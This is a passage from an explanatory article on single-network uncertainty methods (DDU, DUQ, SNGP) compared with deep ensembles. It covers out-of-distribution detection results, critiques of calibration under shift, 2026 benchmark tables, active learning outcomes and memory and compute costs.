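Feature density matched or slightly exceeded the mutual information of five networks on all three CIFAR-10 tests (97.2%, 91.3% and 90.9%). DUQ did worse than an ordinary network's softmax entropy on all three, so replacing softmax doesn't guarantee an improvement.

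The source of DDU's advantage varied with the training set. When networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, DDU's AUROC was 10.1 points higher than that of softmax entropy in an ordinary network. But spectral normalisation alone raised the AUROC of softmax entropy by 8 points, so using the density instead of the entropy added only about 2. When networks were trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation did not improve softmax entropy on SVHN, and the whole 3.4-point gain came from the density.

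In active learning on ordinary MNIST digits, DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, only five more than an ensemble using mutual information needed. DDU required 28 retrained networks, while the ensemble required 81.

These results depend on the architecture. On ImageNet-O, the feature density of VGG-16, which has no residual connections, had an AUROC of 51.7%, barely above chance, while the mutual information of three VGG-16 networks scored 56.6%. With ResNet-50, density scored higher, at 59.4% compared with 55.5% for mutual information. DDU therefore can't replace an ensemble for every existing classifier.

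### Recognising a shift and predicting errors

Postels and colleagues object that detecting unfamiliar images doesn't show that a score is useful for judging predictions, because detection doesn't require any information about the classifier's performance. For example, a separate program that recognised fog could detect foggy photos perfectly without indicating which of them the classifier gets wrong. They therefore tested calibration, which they define as how well uncertainty tracks a model's performance as the data gradually change.

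Suppose light fog sharply lowers the app's feature density but reduces its accuracy only from 95% to 94%, while a new camera lowers the density slightly but reduces accuracy to 60%. Low density would make the fog easy to detect, but a user who rejected photos with low density would reject foggy photos before the new camera's photos, which the app gets wrong far more often.

Postels and colleagues tested methods including DUQ, SNGP and DDU, with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and the softmax entropy of an ordinary network as baselines. For image classification, they artificially corrupted the test images and varied the strength of each method's regularisation. They then adapted the methods to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, and tested them on corrupted street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and on more realistic changes in the driving simulator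 CARLA.

The methods scaled to segmentation and detected out-of-distribution inputs well, but Postels and colleagues concluded that poor calibration under artificial and realistic shifts undermines their practical value. They also found that the strength of some regularisation techniques was only weakly related to detection and calibration. This counts against the usual explanation that regularising the features makes the methods' uncertainty reliable.

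The criticism affects DDU in particular because DDU computes its density without checking whether the network classifies the training photos correctly. However, tracking errors is not quite the same as measuring epistemic uncertainty, since some errors, such as those caused by heavy blur, come from aleatoric uncertainty. DDU also uses low density only as a reason to distrust predictions, not to estimate how often they are wrong.

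### Evaluations in 2026

In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues compared these methods with ensembles of ten networks. The table gives the AUROC in percent. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100, and the far images show digits, house numbers, textures and places.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
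| DDU, feature density | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| DUQ | 85.7 | 90.2 | – | – |
| SNGP | 84.7 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Ten networks, mutual information | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU did about as well as the ensemble, which confirms the original result. On ImageNet, it was better than an ordinary network at detecting far images but almost 10 points worse at detecting near ones. SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four columns. Its scores came from applying the entropy identity to 100 samples, which Mukhoti and colleagues consider unsound, so another score might have done better.

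The ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained weights. This probably disadvantaged the ensemble, whose members differed only through the randomness of further training. It may also have disadvantaged DDU, if the pretrained features had already collapsed before spectral normalisation began. The number of training photos may also have hurt DDU, because ImageNet has about 1,280 per class, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With fewer photos than features, the covariance matrix for a class has no inverse, so the density is undefined without some correction, and the scores may depend heavily on which correction is used.

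In active learning, DDU's results varied even more. Hofman and colleagues averaged test accuracy over all rounds of labelling. On CIFAR-10, selecting examples by feature density gave 81.4%, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary network trained on random examples and 84.3% for the ensemble's mutual information. On a synthetic table of measurements, density gave only 69.3%, far below the 87.5% for random examples, while DDU's total uncertainty, presumably its softmax entropy, gave 83.9%. The classifier for the tables had two plain hidden layers and lacked the residual connections that DDU requires. But the result also suggests that the most unusual examples are not always the most informative to label, even though density had worked very well with a pool full of ambiguous digits.

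Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to users who need one method for every task, and DDU as a sound alternative when efficiency matters. Their CIFAR-10 results support the DDU recommendation better than their ImageNet results do.

Gillis and Trappenberg are more favourable to single-network methods in their 2026 survey. They rate DUQ, DDU and a related method together as comparable to deep ensembles at out-of-distribution detection, and SNGP as slightly below. The main evidence they cite for each rating comes from the researchers who proposed DDU and SNGP. That evidence does not support the rating for DUQ, which scored below ordinary softmax entropy in the CIFAR-10 tests. Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that single-network methods do not represent disagreement between different solutions that fit the training data.

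### Costs in training and inference

Gillis and Trappenberg express resource use as multiples of what one ordinary network needs. In the table, M is the number of ensemble members and S is the number of dropout passes.

| Method | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S |
| SNGP | 1, plus spectral normalisation | 1 |
| DUQ and DDU | 1, plus a gradient penalty or density fitting | 1 |

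Hofman and colleagues trained a single model on ImageNet in about 3 hours and an ensemble in about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, a single model took about 30 minutes and an ensemble about 5 hours. The ImageNet times cover only the further training of pretrained networks, so training an ensemble from scratch would take many more hours.

The multiples in the table leave out the memory and computation needed to store and evaluate the density, which grow with the number of classes and the square of the number of features. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ten covariance matrices contain about 1.3 million distinct numbers, compared with about 11 million weights in the network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a full matrix for each of the 1,000 classes would require about 2.1 billion numbers. An ensemble of ten such networks has only about 256 million weights, so it would need less memory than DDU. Evaluating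 all 1,000 Gaussians would also take at least 2 billion multiplications per photo, about half as many as running the network. Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes, as Lee and colleagues did, would remove nearly all of the extra memory, but the Gaussians would fit less well if the spread of features differs between classes.
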